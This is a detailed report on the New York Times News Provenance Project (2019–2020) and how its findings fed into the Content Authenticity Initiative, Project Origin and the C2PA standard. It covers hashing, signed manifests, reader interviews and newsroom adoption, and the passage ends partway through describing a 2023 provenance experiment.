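# The New York Times News Provenance Project's legacy in the Content Authenticity Initiative, Project Origin and C2PA

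## What the New York Times tested and learned about news photos, 2019–2020

The New York Times's research and development team ran the News Provenance Project (NPP) in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether people on social media would judge news photos better if they could see where each photo came from. Provenance here means the record of where a piece of media came from and what people did to it afterwards. Such a record can show who took a picture, where and when, but not whether the caption is fair or the scene was staged.

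In the same period the Times joined the software company Adobe in the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), and founded Project Origin with the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and Microsoft. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), the news industry's standards body, describes in *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* how the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) brought the two efforts together. Companies now use the C2PA standard to label AI-generated media, so the Times's small experiment has some importance outside newspapers. Judging how much of the standard goes back to that experiment requires some detail about what the Times built and how readers responded to it.

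### Metadata, hashes, signatures and blockchains

A news photo normally carries metadata, meaning information stored with the file, such as the photographer's name, the date, the place and the caption. IPTC defines the fields that news organizations fill in. Thousands of fields and values are possible, but only a few dozen are always in use, according to Ivancsics and Ghosh, two Brown Institute fellows who worked on the NPP in the summer of 2019 and described it in January 2020. But social media platforms and publishers often strip the metadata out for security reasons, or leave it buried in the file where readers won't find it, according to Starling Lab's *Image authentication*, an account of similar work with the news agency Reuters.

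Engineers can track a file by computing its cryptographic hash, a short code that depends on every bit of the file. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of SHA-256, a common method whose output is 64 characters long whether the input is one word or a large image. Changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same code. A cryptographic hash is therefore very good for proving that two files are identical, but it can't be used to recognize a photo that a platform has shrunk, because the shrunken copy is a different file. To recognize such copies, engineers use a perceptual hash, which a program computes from how the image looks and which should stay roughly the same after resizing or compression.

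Digital signatures show who vouches for data. The signer has two mathematically related keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed the data and that the data has not changed since, but this does not show that the data is true.

A blockchain combines these parts into a ledger, a shared record in which nobody can alter past entries unnoticed. Members of the network sign their entries, and the software groups them into blocks, each containing the hash of the one before it. If someone rewrites an old entry, its block's hash no longer matches the value in the next block, and other members' copies reveal the difference. Anyone may take part in a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin, but the Times used a permissioned blockchain, which admits only known members, built on the open-source system Hyperledger Fabric. In *Hyperledger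 Fabric*, Androulaki, Barger and colleagues (2018) recommend such networks for groups that share a goal without fully trusting one another, a description that fits competing newspapers. Every full member of a Fabric network keeps the complete chain of past entries and a snapshot of the latest state. If an editor corrects a caption, readers will see the new version, while the old one stays in the chain.

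### The prototype

The Times announced the project on July 23, 2019, planned to run the first phase until late that year, and invited other news organizations to join, according to The Block's *New York Times to fight fake news using IBM's blockchain tech* (2019). The team started with photojournalism because photos are easy to manipulate, and platforms, messaging apps and search engines do little to slow their spread afterward. It hypothesized only that adding context to images "might have a positive or clarifying effect", according to the launch post excerpted in Price's *The New York Times Introduces the "News Provenance Project"* (2019).

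IBM Garage, a unit of IBM that had carried out similar projects in other industries, built the proof of concept. The Block's *New York Times publishes details about its blockchain prototype project* (2020) quotes at length a June 2020 post by Pooja Reddy, a product manager at the Times. Reddy wrote that the project used a blockchain mainly because it could preserve a photo's full history separately from the image file. A separate record survives when a platform strips the file's metadata, but it needs a dependable link back to the photo, and the team had more trouble with that link than with anything else it built.

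The system had a mock social media site and a network of test news organizations that shared ownership of the ledger. IBM's engineers loaded photo metadata from two publishers. Ledger Insights, a trade site, reports that the network checked users' identities and controlled who could change metadata, and that the data model followed the IPTC fields. The designers kept the fields that would fit in a pop-up window over a photo in a feed: the time and place of capture, the original caption and its writer, keywords, and the people and locations in the picture.

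IPTC had no field for the history of where a photo had appeared, so IBM's team added a "Publishing Record" that only the publisher could modify. Each photo had a single original record on the blockchain, which could be edited, but every edit was logged. Any number of Publishing Records could link to that original. If one newspaper ran a picture in 2012 and another ran it in 2019, both Publishing Records would link to the same original record, and a reader could follow the picture from one publication to the next.

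In the team's demonstration, a user named Susie posts a photo of a fire and writes that the world is watching it "burn in real time". The feed displays a caption and location next to the photo, and shows that it was taken seven years earlier. Clicking "More" brings up a longer caption, the names of the photographer and the news outlet, and other pictures of the fire. Clicking "History of This Photo" then opens the publication history from the blockchain. Nieman Lab's *Here's how The New York Times tested blockchain to help you identify* (2020) describes these screens.

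Susie's photo is unaltered, so a forensic test for manipulation would find nothing wrong with it. A label reading "authentic" would be correct but would leave her followers as misinformed as before, because only the date shows that the post is misleading. Ivancsics and Ghosh describe similar real cases, including a picture of Pakistani refugees in Greece that circulated as a crowd waiting at the southern border of the United States, and a picture of an Indian landfill passed off as trash left by climate protesters. The team controlled both the ledger and the feed in the demonstration, but on a real platform somebody would first have to establish that the file in Susie's post is a copy of the photo in the ledger.

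### The browser extension and the matching problem

The Times' own developers faced that difficulty in a second prototype, an extension for Google's Chrome browser. They built it in case social media companies never joined the network and readers needed another way to look up a photo. As a user scrolled through the live Twitter feed, the extension collected the address of each image, computed a perceptual hash of 64 digits and compared it with the hashes in a database. Each entry also held the photo's source, the date and place of capture, the original caption and some descriptive tags. The developers made the lookup run without a click, partly because information already on the screen is harder to ignore.

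Twitter had removed all metadata and gave each picture its own URL, so the extension could identify an image only by its appearance. Exact matches were hard to get because Twitter usually showed photos at lower resolution than the originals, and the perceptual hash changed with the resolution. The developers loosened the comparison to accept hashes that differed somewhat. If matching is loosened too far in any such system, it will treat two different pictures as the same one.

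Altered pictures were harder to match. Ivancsics and Ghosh found that even a slight modification could change the perceptual hash significantly, so the program would wrongly report that the database held nothing similar. They tried adding a second test, using a computer vision service that tags the contents of an image. For an empty classroom, it might return "desk" with 90 percent confidence and "chair" with 80. But the service returned different tags for the same image at different resolutions, the kind of variation the test was supposed to handle. They went back to the perceptual hash as the main criterion, and when it found no match, the extension returned nothing.

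An empty result is ambiguous. It could mean that no news organization ever registered the photo, or that someone doctored a registered photo, which is when a reader most needs the original. Reddy's post acknowledged that both techniques needed further refinement, according to CoinGeek's *New York Times blockchain has a long way to go*. Ivancsics and Ghosh had presented perceptual hashing only as good enough for a prototype.

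### What 34 readers told the team

Alongside the engineering, the team interviewed 34 news consumers in three rounds. In the first round, it asked 15 people how they thought about misinformation and why they trusted or distrusted news photos. Seven people then tried several prototype designs, and 12 more tried a single design. The participants were daily social media users with a range of backgrounds and political leanings, according to Concurrent Media's *The Real News on Blockchain* (2020).

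The team sorted the first 15 people into four types by how much they trusted news outlets and how much they noticed contextual clues such as source, caption and date.

| Type | Trust | Awareness | How the team described them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrustful news skeptic | Low | High | Looks for evidence of media bias; doubts the framing of a story more than facts such as when and where a photo was taken |
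| Confident digital news subscriber | High | High | Comfortable telling true from false with information from trusted outlets; dislikes appearing misinformed |
| Media-jaded localist | Low | Low | Feels marginalized by mainstream media; may accept claims from unofficial accounts uncritically |
| Late-adopter media traditionalist | High | Low | At home with television and newspapers, less so with news in a social feed |

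The researchers expected provenance information to help most where trust was already high, among the traditionalists, who lacked the skills to assess posts, and the confident subscribers, who could use more context. Concurrent Media was more pessimistic, concluding that the information would matter only to some kinds of reader and that no technology would reconcile their differences. The entry for the skeptics gives slightly more reason for optimism. People who assume that every outlet slants its stories may still accept a date and a place, which are all a reader needs in the fire example.

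Emily Saltz, who led the project's user experience work, told Nieman Lab that participants tended to accept almost all images at first glance, whatever the subject. When they rated a post as less credible, they were usually reacting to a perceived slant in the caption or headline and seldom suspected that someone had edited the photo. According to the Times' own write-up, excerpted in beSpacific's *How Do People Decide Whether to Trust a Photo on Social Media?*, a word like "shocking" made people immediately skeptical, while a flat, newsy style seemed more objective.

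The prototype tests showed, more specifically, that a checkmark like the one Twitter gave verified accounts was not enough to make people confident in an image. They preferred the word "sourced", with a way to follow up the information, to "verified", which required them to rely on someone else's endorsement. Seeing several pictures of an event did more to convince them that it had happened than seeing the edit history of one picture. They also wanted to see the process behind the label and to know that someone would answer for mistakes. If a publisher attached a provenance signal to wrong information, as might easily happen with breaking news, a user might not trust the signal again.

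Blockchain terms such as "immutability" and "encrypted database" made little impression on readers, Concurrent Media reports. Ivancsics and Ghosh describe users who became confused or distrustful when they learned that a "blockchain network" had authenticated the metadata, because the word "blockchain" made them think of gambling and dark money. The team removed the word from the interface.

Accounts differ on how useful participants found a photo's publication history. Ivancsics and Ghosh recall that participants found the timeline of a photo's appearances one of the most useful clues, which led to the Publishing Record. According to the Times' published findings, people were less interested in how publishers had used a photo than in other headlines, captions, summaries and links about the event. The difference may come from different stages of the design, since the two fellows worked on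 the project over the summer and the published findings describe reactions to the finished feed. The later finding deserves more weight for that reason, and it fits the team's broader observation that people on social platforms look for context because a story interests them and are not usually trying to establish whether a photo is real.

The 34 interviews were a good way to learn what confuses people, which words put them off and what they look at first. They cannot show how common each type of reader is, since 15 people spread over four types is about four per type. They also cannot measure an effect. Reddy wrote that the prototype "effectively helped" users make informed judgments, but that rests on two rounds with 19 participants, who knew they were looking at a test and were probably paying more attention than someone scrolling on a phone. Marc Lavallee, who headed the research and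 development team, did not present the work as a survey and described its aim as finding safeguards for people likely to be fooled. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) still treated the effect of provenance on users' perceptions as an open question, and *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) measured it by experiment.

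### The obstacles

Reddy's post listed practical problems that the prototype had set aside. One was verifying the changes that members make. When a newspaper adds the name of an event to a photo's record, the ledger preserves the addition and who made it, but someone still has to check whether it is right. Another was linking copies to originals, which had already proved difficult with the extension. The last was access, because the network would be useful only if many kinds of outlet joined, so the barrier to entry had to be as low as possible.

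Lavallee also worried that if only large publishers could attach provenance signals to their pictures, readers might start to suspect anything without one, which would hurt small and local outlets. He wanted a tool as easy to install as the blogging software WordPress. Ivancsics and Ghosh asked how rival organizations would govern a shared record together, a question that had not arisen in the test network.

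Even a cheap, well-run network would depend on companies outside it. Sasha Koren, who led the project, wrote that the full vision needed changes at every step from taking a photo to displaying it. Camera makers would have to help photographers set the exact time, date and location. Every publisher would have to follow a common metadata standard such as IPTC's, and platforms from Google and Facebook to WhatsApp would have to display the metadata consistently. Koren called the proof of concept a small drop in a very big bucket. When the Times announced that 2020 would be a year of execution and began looking for collaborators, it was already working with Adobe and Twitter on the CAI.

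### Lessons of the project

1. Many misleading photos are genuine photos in a false context. A date and a place can expose them where a test for tampering cannot.
2. Platforms strip metadata, so a provenance record has to survive inside the file or sit elsewhere with a dependable link back to it.
3. Perceptual hashing alone did not provide that link, and it was weakest on altered images.
4. A badge is not enough. Readers want named sources and details they can open and check for themselves.
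5. Readers care more about the event than about the file, and other pictures of the event persuade them better than an edit history.
6. A provenance label on wrong information can cost the label its credibility, so publishers need to check what they enter and answer for errors.
7. The underlying technology should stay out of the reader's sight.
8. Camera makers, publishers and platforms have to act together, on terms that small publishers can afford.

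## The Times in the Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, 2019–2021

The Times found partners well before it published the results of the NPP. Adobe announced the CAI together with the Times and Twitter on November 4, 2019, at its annual MAX conference. Around the same time, the Times was talking to the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and Microsoft about what became Project Origin. The two groups had similar aims and shared several people, but they started from different designs. Neither adopted the ledger that IBM built for the Times.

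### The Content Authenticity Initiative

Adobe led the technical work from the start. It already had a team exploring the architecture and was asking other companies for comments, according to its *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019). Each member was supposed to contribute technical and business knowledge, and the partners also promised to teach consumers about digital media. In the press release, Adobe (2019) described an opt-in system for attaching attribution data to work that creators and publishers chose to share. The company showed a prototype inside Photoshop at the conference. In these texts Adobe gave neither the Times nor Twitter a specific technical task, and it did not mention the NPP. Lavallee said in the release that creators, publishers and platforms would have to work together through open standards, which the NPP team also concluded.

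The CAI published its design as a white paper in August 2020. In *CAI Achieves Milestone*, the CAI's director, Parsons, lists eleven authors. Three are from Adobe and one, Lavallee, is from the Times. The others came from the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft, two universities, the photo authentication company Truepic and the human rights organization WITNESS. Scott Lowenstein of the Times was a contributor. The Times therefore had a say in the design, but the list doesn't show which ideas came from the Times.

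*The Content Authenticity Initiative*, by Rosenthol, Parsons and colleagues, describes a photo's record made up of assertions and claims. An assertion is a statement about the file by a person, device or program, such as when a camera took the picture or what an editor did to it. To make a claim, the software computes a hash of each assertion, combines these with a hash of the image data, and signs the result. If anyone later changes the image or an assertion, the hashes no longer match. After each important step, such as an edit or publication, the software adds a new claim that refers to the previous one, so the claims form a chain back to the camera.

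The signature usually belongs to the company that makes the camera or program, so a photographer can stay anonymous. Software that checks signatures would accept only those from companies on a trust list, which CAI members would draw up. A publisher could remove an assertion that might endanger someone, such as a location, but the record would show that a location had been removed.

The record can sit inside the file, in the cloud or partly in each. Starling Lab, which tested the early software, emphasized keeping it in the file and described the photo as a "self-sufficient container for information". This approach is close to the opposite of the NPP's shared ledger. Rosenthol and colleagues had considered ledgers but decided against requiring a single one because it might not scale to all the world's content and would conflict with the aim of decentralization. Any company could still add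 a ledger as a second check.

Keeping the record in the file avoids the problem that defeated the Times' Chrome extension, since nobody has to recognize a picture by its appearance. But if a platform strips the metadata, the provenance is lost. The white paper's example of a news photo assumes a cooperative platform, which compresses and crops the picture but keeps the CAI data and adds its own changes to the chain. The Times' developers had found that Twitter removed all metadata. Rosenthol and colleagues also concede that a malicious user could strip the data and sign the picture as their own, or photograph a screen. As remedies, they suggest watermarks and a search for similar images, which would make matching by appearance an optional addition.

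The CAI's design also lacked the links between publications that the NPP's ledger provided. A chain of claims leads only to a photo's earlier versions, so if two newspapers publish the same photo, neither copy links to the other.

The advice on how to display provenance data partly matches the NPP's findings. Rosenthol and colleagues recommend showing a little information at first and more on request, as the NPP's mock feed did. They also say an icon should indicate only that the data is present and verified, never that the content is authentic. Lavallee may well have argued for both, but showing details in layers is a standard technique that Adobe's designers would have known anyway. For the top level, Rosenthol and colleagues recommend showing when, how and by whom a file was modified, although the NPP's participants had cared more about the event than about the editing.

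WITNESS, whose program director Sam Gregory co-wrote the white paper, published its own assessment, *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020). It praises the option to redact and the lack of any requirement to identify oneself. It also points out that nobody had settled who would govern the trust list, which could shut out small or non-commercial projects, and that there was no provision for independent audits. A system like this could put a heavier burden of proof on people who have good reasons to stay outside it, such as activists filming abuses by their own government.

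### The "secure sourcing" prototype

In May 2021 the Times tried the CAI's design on its own photos. The main account is the Content Authenticity Initiative's *New York Times R&D Team Launches a Pragmatic Use Case*, and the process had four steps:

1. Niko Koppel took pictures with a test phone from Truepic and the chipmaker Qualcomm. The phone attached signed facts to each photo at the moment of capture, including the time and place.
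2. The team edited the pictures in a prerelease version of Photoshop, which recorded the edits.
3. The team published them through Prismic, its content management system, the software with which it put pages online.
4. The web page displayed the record in a panel to the right of the photo, using an early CAI developer kit. Readers could see where and when the picture originated and how someone had edited it.

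The Times was an early user of the Content Authenticity Initiative's tools but not the first, even in news. On November 15, 2020, Sara Naomi Lewkowicz had photographed a dancer in New York with the prototype phone, which Truepic had announced as the first with photo capture secured in the device's own hardware. The CAI's *Secure Mode Enabled* presents her pictures as the first images with CAI attribution. Starling Lab and Reuters had also tried the CAI's tools in a project on the US presidential transition.

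The Content Authenticity Initiative writes that the Times' team was "building off their previous work" in the NPP, and Aldred, in *New tech is coming to help fight the spread of misinformation*, also says the tools draw on the NPP's findings. Neither specifies which findings. The clearest continuity is in the problem they address. Aldred's example is a photo of a McDonald's that burned down in a grease fire in 2016, which people passed off in 2020 as the work of rioters. The NPP's fire demonstration addressed the same kind of misuse with the same remedy.

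The new system dropped the blockchain ledger. Digital Camera World's *Restoring faith in photojournalism* calls the system blockchain-based, but the Content Authenticity Initiative describes data sealed to the images and mentions no blockchain, so the magazine probably confused the two projects.

Aldred doubted that the system would cope with sites or users that strip metadata. The prototype could not test this because the Times controlled the page where the photos appeared. It showed that a signed record can get from the camera to the reader if everyone along the way cooperates.

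### How Project Origin began

Project Origin started as a response to deepfakes, videos in which AI makes people appear to say things they never said. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2019, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft showed several to the director of a major news organization, who asked what could be done. Horvitz recalls in a 2021 post for Microsoft that he soon sketched a solution and asked colleagues whether they could build a "glass-to-glass" system, which would confirm that the pixels on a viewer's screen properly represent the light that reached the camera. This work led to AMP (Authentication of Media via Provenance).

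Microsoft met the Times and CBC/Radio-Canada through the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings technology companies together with media and civil society groups. In late May 2019 the Partnership held a workshop in London with the BBC and WITNESS. All four future Project Origin partners attended, as did Facebook and Twitter. *Protecting Public Discourse from AI-Generated Mis/Disinformation* (Leibowicz, Ellis and Gregory, 2019) lists the questions participants discussed in the session on provenance: how news organizations could agree on a common signal that content is genuine, how platforms would check it, and whether they wanted such a system.

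Lavallee and Lowenstein helped Aythora, Burke-Agüero and others write the alliance's 2020 conference paper, the best evidence of what each partner contributed. *Multi-Stakeholder Media Provenance Management to Counter Synthetic Media Risks in News Publishing* traces Origin to three projects that began separately: the NPP, a provenance project by the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada, and AMP. The groups learned of one another in discussions such as the London workshop, held two months before the Times announced the NPP.

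Dates for the start of Origin range from 2018 to 2020, partly because the alliance formed gradually. The conference paper's reference list gives 2018 as the date of the NPP, not of Origin. The partners met and the name came into use during 2019. DW's *DG7 launch project against disinformation* (December 5, 2019) credits "Project Origin" to CBC/Radio-Canada, the Times and the BBC, but not Microsoft.

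Horvitz writes that the four organizations set up the project in 2020. EBU's *Trusted News Initiative steps up global fight against disinformation* (2020) reports that the Trusted News Initiative, a group of news and technology organizations, agreed that July to engage with Origin's technology. In September, Burt and Horvitz's *New steps to combat disinformation* announced that Microsoft's technology would power Origin and that the three news organizations would test it. It is therefore better to date the idea to 2019 and the four-member alliance to 2020.

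### Why the partners chose provenance

Aythora and colleagues compare three defenses against deepfakes in the news. They accept that media education is effective, but it works by making people more skeptical, and publishers have spent decades trying to earn trust and don't want audiences to doubt everything. Detection software may work only for a while. Some deepfakes come from generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes fakes, another tries to detect them, and both improve by competing, so anyone with a good detector can use it to train a better generator. The remaining defense is provenance, which helps audiences identify genuine reports instead of looking for fakes.

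England, Malvar and colleagues (2020) write in *AMP* that detection is "destined to fail" as fakes improve. Microsoft still thought detection was useful in the short run. When Burt and Horvitz announced the authentication technology, they also introduced a deepfake detector for use before the 2020 US election.

The argument is reasonable, but provenance applies to far fewer cases than a working detector would. It can show that a video with the BBC's logo did not come from the BBC. For an anonymous clip that no publisher has claimed, it can show little more than that nobody has vouched for it. Aythora and colleagues accept that Origin would be only one part of a wider solution.

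### How AMP works

AMP depends on a manifest, a signed bundle of statements and hashes that identifies a media file and its publisher. For a photo the manifest can contain a single hash of the file. Video needs more, because viewers shouldn't have to download a whole program before the browser can check it, and they often skip around. England and colleagues therefore divide the video into chunks, each of perhaps a few seconds. The process runs as follows:

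1. The publisher encodes the video at several quality levels to suit fast and slow connections.
2. Its software computes a SHA-256 hash of every chunk and puts the hashes, in order, into a manifest with an identifier and a copyright notice.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with its secret key.
4. It registers a hash of the manifest, along with the copyright notice, on a ledger. The ledger returns a signed receipt.
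5. It uploads the manifest to a public database and releases the video.
6. When somebody plays the video, the browser computes the hashes of the chunks as they arrive and looks in the database for a manifest that contains them.
7. The browser checks the publisher's signature and the ledger's receipt. If both are valid, it tells the viewer that the video is authentic.

The signature identifies a publisher only if someone has checked who holds the key. An alliance of participants would therefore verify news organizations and issue certificates to them, and each organization could then issue certificates to its bureaus or reporters.

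Both AMP and the NPP used a permissioned blockchain, but the resemblance is fairly superficial. The NPP's ledger held the captions, dates and publication history that readers would see, while AMP's holds little more than a fingerprint of each manifest, to prove that the publisher registered it. Microsoft built AMP's ledger on its own Confidential Consortium Framework, and everyone who wrote the AMP paper worked there.

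England and colleagues also tested whether the ledger could operate at internet scale. They expected up to a billion new entries a day, or about 11,600 a second, and their prototype handled at least 30,000 a second in every configuration.

### Transcoding

The weak point is step 6. Companies that deliver video over the internet routinely transcode it, decoding and re-encoding it to suit the viewer's screen and connection. The picture looks almost the same, but the bits are different, so every cryptographic hash changes and the browser finds no match. Transcoding can also delete the metadata, including any signatures stored there.

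If the delivery company cooperates, it can make a new manifest for each version that points back to the publisher's original. AMP doesn't check that the new version is faithful, so the viewer has to trust whoever signed it. Making manifests for every version also adds work. England and colleagues imagine 10,000 publishers that each release 100 ten-minute clips a day, with 100 versions of every clip, which comes to 2.2 trillion chunks a year. They estimate the index of hashes at 1.4 terabytes, small enough for one machine, but at their 64 bytes per chunk this covers only the 22 billion chunks of the original videos. An index of all the versions would be a hundred times larger, though they expect it would be easy to split across machines.

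If the delivery company does not cooperate, the system has to identify the content from a watermark or a fingerprint that survives transcoding. The BBC had already built a browser extension that compared the sound of a playing video with fingerprints of the original audio.

### Positive, negative and neutral signals

Aythora and colleagues planned for the system to show one of three signals. A positive signal would confirm that a video came from its stated publisher and had undergone only harmless changes, such as transcoding. Malicious edits would produce a negative signal. The system would show a neutral signal when it could not determine which applied.

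Telling harmless changes from malicious ones is hard. Someone can make a politician seem drunk by slowing down a video, and Aythora and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of edit can be technically very similar to routine processing.

They expected neutral signals in most cases at first, since few publishers would have joined, and insisted that missing provenance should not make viewers distrust a report. Lavallee, who co-wrote the paper, had the same worry about small news outlets in the NPP, though the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada had similar reasons to raise it. The AMP prototype already worked roughly this way. Its browser extension showed a green check mark for a video it could authenticate and a blank icon for any other.

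### What Origin took from the NPP

Aythora and colleagues write that Origin's "future user experience will be based on findings" from the NPP, which would guide both browser extensions and prototype websites. They conclude from those findings that familiar details such as date, location, source and related photos build more trust than descriptions of a technical process. The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada also contributed user research, and Microsoft contributed its extension, but the paper gives the NPP the leading role in deciding what viewers would see. It relies on AMP for the underlying technology.

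The interfaces that followed did not fully carry out this plan. EBU describes a small color indicator with a message, and Microsoft's *Project Origin* illustrates the idea with red and green seals. NPP participants had found simple badges unconvincing.

The difference matters because a valid signature doesn't prove that a picture or video is being shown in its original context. Aythora and colleagues include pictures in a false context among the threats they want to address. Yet if somebody reposts an old, unaltered BBC video as today's news, every hash will match and the viewer will get a positive signal. Only a visible date would help, as in the NPP's fire example.

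Aythora and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a positive signal. They write that a link between a story and its publisher is "in no way an editorial endorsement" of the story, and they treat trustworthiness as something a news organization must bring to the system. The CAI's white paper includes much the same warning about valid data, so the idea is hard to credit to any one partner.

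The Times kept a looser connection to Origin in later years. IPTC (2023) lists Microsoft, the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada as members of the steering committee, and the Times's research and development department as a participant in its meetings.

By 2020 the two efforts had largely divided the work. Origin tracked a story from the publisher to the viewer, while Adobe and its partners recorded what happened between the camera and the newsroom. Lavallee and three representatives of the other Origin partners had helped write both the CAI's white paper and the Origin paper, and the groups were already discussing a single open standard to cover everything from camera to viewer.

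## The shared C2PA standard and its use in news, 2021–2025

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the C2PA on February 22, 2021. The Times had helped found both the CAI and Project Origin but was not a founder of the C2PA. The founders merged only the technical specifications. C2PA (2021) said in its founding press release that the CAI and Project Origin would continue separately, working on adoption, prototypes and education in their own communities. Adobe's specifications had dealt mostly with still images and Microsoft's almost entirely with video, according to *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024).

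Some later accounts give the Times a larger role. EBU's *France Télévisions leads the way with operational adoption of C2PA* (2025) lists the newspaper among the developers of the C2PA protocol, but it contributed at most indirectly. Lavallee had co-written papers for both the Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, and C2PA's charter promised to draw on those groups' requirements.

By November 2026, C2PA's *Membership* list included the Times as a contributor, though the list does not give joining dates. Contributor membership is free and open to anyone, according to C2PA's introductory slides. Under the project's Joint Development Foundation agreement, contributors can join working groups that the steering committee designates, but they have no seat on the committee. Of the four original Origin partners, Microsoft and the BBC therefore help run the C2PA, while CBC/Radio-Canada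 and the Times do not.

### How a manifest works

A C2PA manifest has much the same structure as the records in the CAI's white paper, and Microsoft's AMP had already used the word "manifest". The public name for these records is Content Credentials. A camera or program that supports the standard produces one as follows:

1. It writes assertions, for example about the camera, the edits and any earlier files that went into this one. At least one assertion must record whether somebody created the file from scratch or opened an existing one, according to C2PA's implementation guidance.
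2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the file's content and adds it as another assertion. This is called a hard binding, because the manifest then fits only that exact content.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim, which also identifies the camera or program. Each manifest has exactly one claim, as a presentation from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) explains.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
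5. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into the manifest, then embeds the manifest in the file or stores it online and puts a link in the file.

Whenever somebody edits the file, the program writes a new manifest and includes the old version as an "ingredient". To check a file, a reader needs a validator, such as a website or browser extension, which recomputes the hashes and verifies the signatures. It also looks for the signer's certificate on a trust list, because anyone can create a pair of keys and sign something. IPTC (2026) tells publishers that they don't need a blockchain or other ledger to use the standard.

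Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a C2PA camera:

1. The camera records the time, the place and its own model, computes a hash of the picture and signs the first manifest.
2. An editor crops out a parked car. The first manifest's hash no longer fits the picture, so the editing program writes a second manifest with a new hash. It records that somebody opened and cropped the picture, and includes the original as an ingredient. If the first manifest has a thumbnail, readers can see what the editor removed.
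3. The newspaper's publishing software shrinks the picture for the web, adds a caption and signs a third manifest, with the cropped version as an ingredient.
4. A reader's validator compares the published picture with the hash in the third manifest, then follows the links back to the camera.

Suppose somebody without a valid key edits the picture to make the water look deeper. If they leave the third manifest alone, its hash no longer matches the picture and the validator reports the change. If they replace the hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and correcting the claim breaks the signature. They could also write a new, internally consistent manifest and sign it with a homemade key, but the certificate would not be on the trust list.

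The simplest attack is still to delete the manifests. The standard allows "soft bindings", which are invisible watermarks or fingerprints computed from the content. A validator can use them to look up a copy of a lost manifest in a database. IPTC warns that all current methods sometimes miss a match or find a false one, so the problem the Times' developers had with perceptual hashes remains in a milder form.

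The standard also shares Project Origin's weakness with old pictures. If somebody reposts a genuine file years later as news of a current flood, it will still pass every check.

### How publishers identify themselves

In the example, publishing software signed the last manifest, but readers will mostly want to know which newspaper published the picture. Version 1.0 of the standard based trust on the identity of the signing key's holder, which could be an organization, a person or a device. Version 2.0, from January 2024, narrowed this to hardware and software. It also separated "created" assertions, which the tool makes itself, from "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere, such as a caption someone typed. According to Trust Over IP (2024), a digital identity group, one reason for the change was that the old assertion for naming a creator did not securely tie the name to the content.

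A spin-off called the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) took over the parts that the C2PA had removed. Its *Identity Assertion* describes a second signature inside the manifest. The publisher signs a list of hashes that refer to particular assertions, so nobody can transfer the signature to a different set of statements. In the flood example, the publishing software would still sign the claim, and the newspaper would sign for the caption and date. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* advises organizations to use this method and gives news as a field where the identity behind the content is often critical.

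Validators then need a second trust list, for publishers. IPTC maintains one for news, the Verified News Publishers List, which continues Project Origin's work. Origin was only a collaboration agreement among a few organizations and had no structure that could grow, so IPTC "adopted" it and set up a Media Provenance Committee. In April 2025 the committee's chair was from CBC/Radio-Canada and the leaders of its three working groups were from the BBC and Media Cluster Norway, an industry group, with none from the Times.

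IPTC launched the list at a broadcasting conference in 2024, and the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada were the first to try it. IPTC later added the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle, the news agencies AFP and NTB, France Télévisions and Ireland's RTÉ. The Times is not among the publishers IPTC names, although an IPTC slide uses the Times as its example of a publisher's signature.

IPTC checks that an applicant is a news publisher but doesn't judge its editorial position or whether its reports are true. IPTC estimated in 2026 that a certificate costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars a year, and most of the expense is in connecting the signing tools to a newsroom's systems. WITNESS and Lavallee had both worried about small outlets, many of which can therefore afford the certificate but may not be able to afford the engineering.

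### Who signs news

The BBC tried the standard on pictures and videos sent in by the public. The BBC Verify team already checked this material by comparing locations and weather and looking for other copies online. *Media Provenance* (Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, 2024) describes a plug-in that turned the team's notes into signed assertions, with almost no extra work for journalists. Readers could open these assertions in a panel under the picture. The phones that took these pictures usually recorded no credentials, so the manifest contained what journalists had found out about a picture. These findings are closer to the context that NPP participants wanted than a list of edits would be.

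France Télévisions has moved from a trial to routine use, signing its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025. IPTC calls it the first news provider in the world to sign its daily news output routinely. The broadcaster publishes each bulletin as a signed video file on a special page of its franceinfo site, where viewers can check it. This helps people who look for the original, but it doesn't warn those who see an unsigned clip on social media.

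IPTC signs every image in the posts on its website. It uses a WordPress plug-in that copies the caption and publication date into the manifest, which is close to the simple tool Lavallee had wanted for small publishers. In Norway, Project Reynir aimed to bring C2PA to 80 percent of newsrooms by the end of 2026. Media Cluster Norway led the project so that about 200 local newspapers would not each have to work out the same process. Its partners included the broadcasters NRK and TV 2 and the publisher Schibsted.

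Few of these projects cover the whole route from camera to reader. Bevan and colleagues concentrated on signing at publication because too few devices and programs supported the standard for them to cover more of that route. A website that makes several sizes of a picture also has to sign each one.

News organizations sometimes have good reason to remove a picture's provenance records, because the exact time and place it was taken can endanger a source. The standard lets publishers redact such details, but many tools don't support this yet, so IPTC recommends "clean slate stamping", in which the publisher deletes all existing manifests and signs a new one with only the information it is willing to vouch for. Readers then can't check the camera's record and have to rely on the publisher's account of the picture.

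### Whether provenance improves readers' judgment

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, by Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, reported an experiment with 595 people in the United States and Britain that measured the effect of provenance information, which the NPP's interviews could not do. Two co-authors worked at Adobe, one of them Parsons, the CAI's director, and another worked at the BBC. Participants rated the pictures and videos in a mock Twitter feed for trust and accuracy, then rated them again after the researchers added provenance panels.

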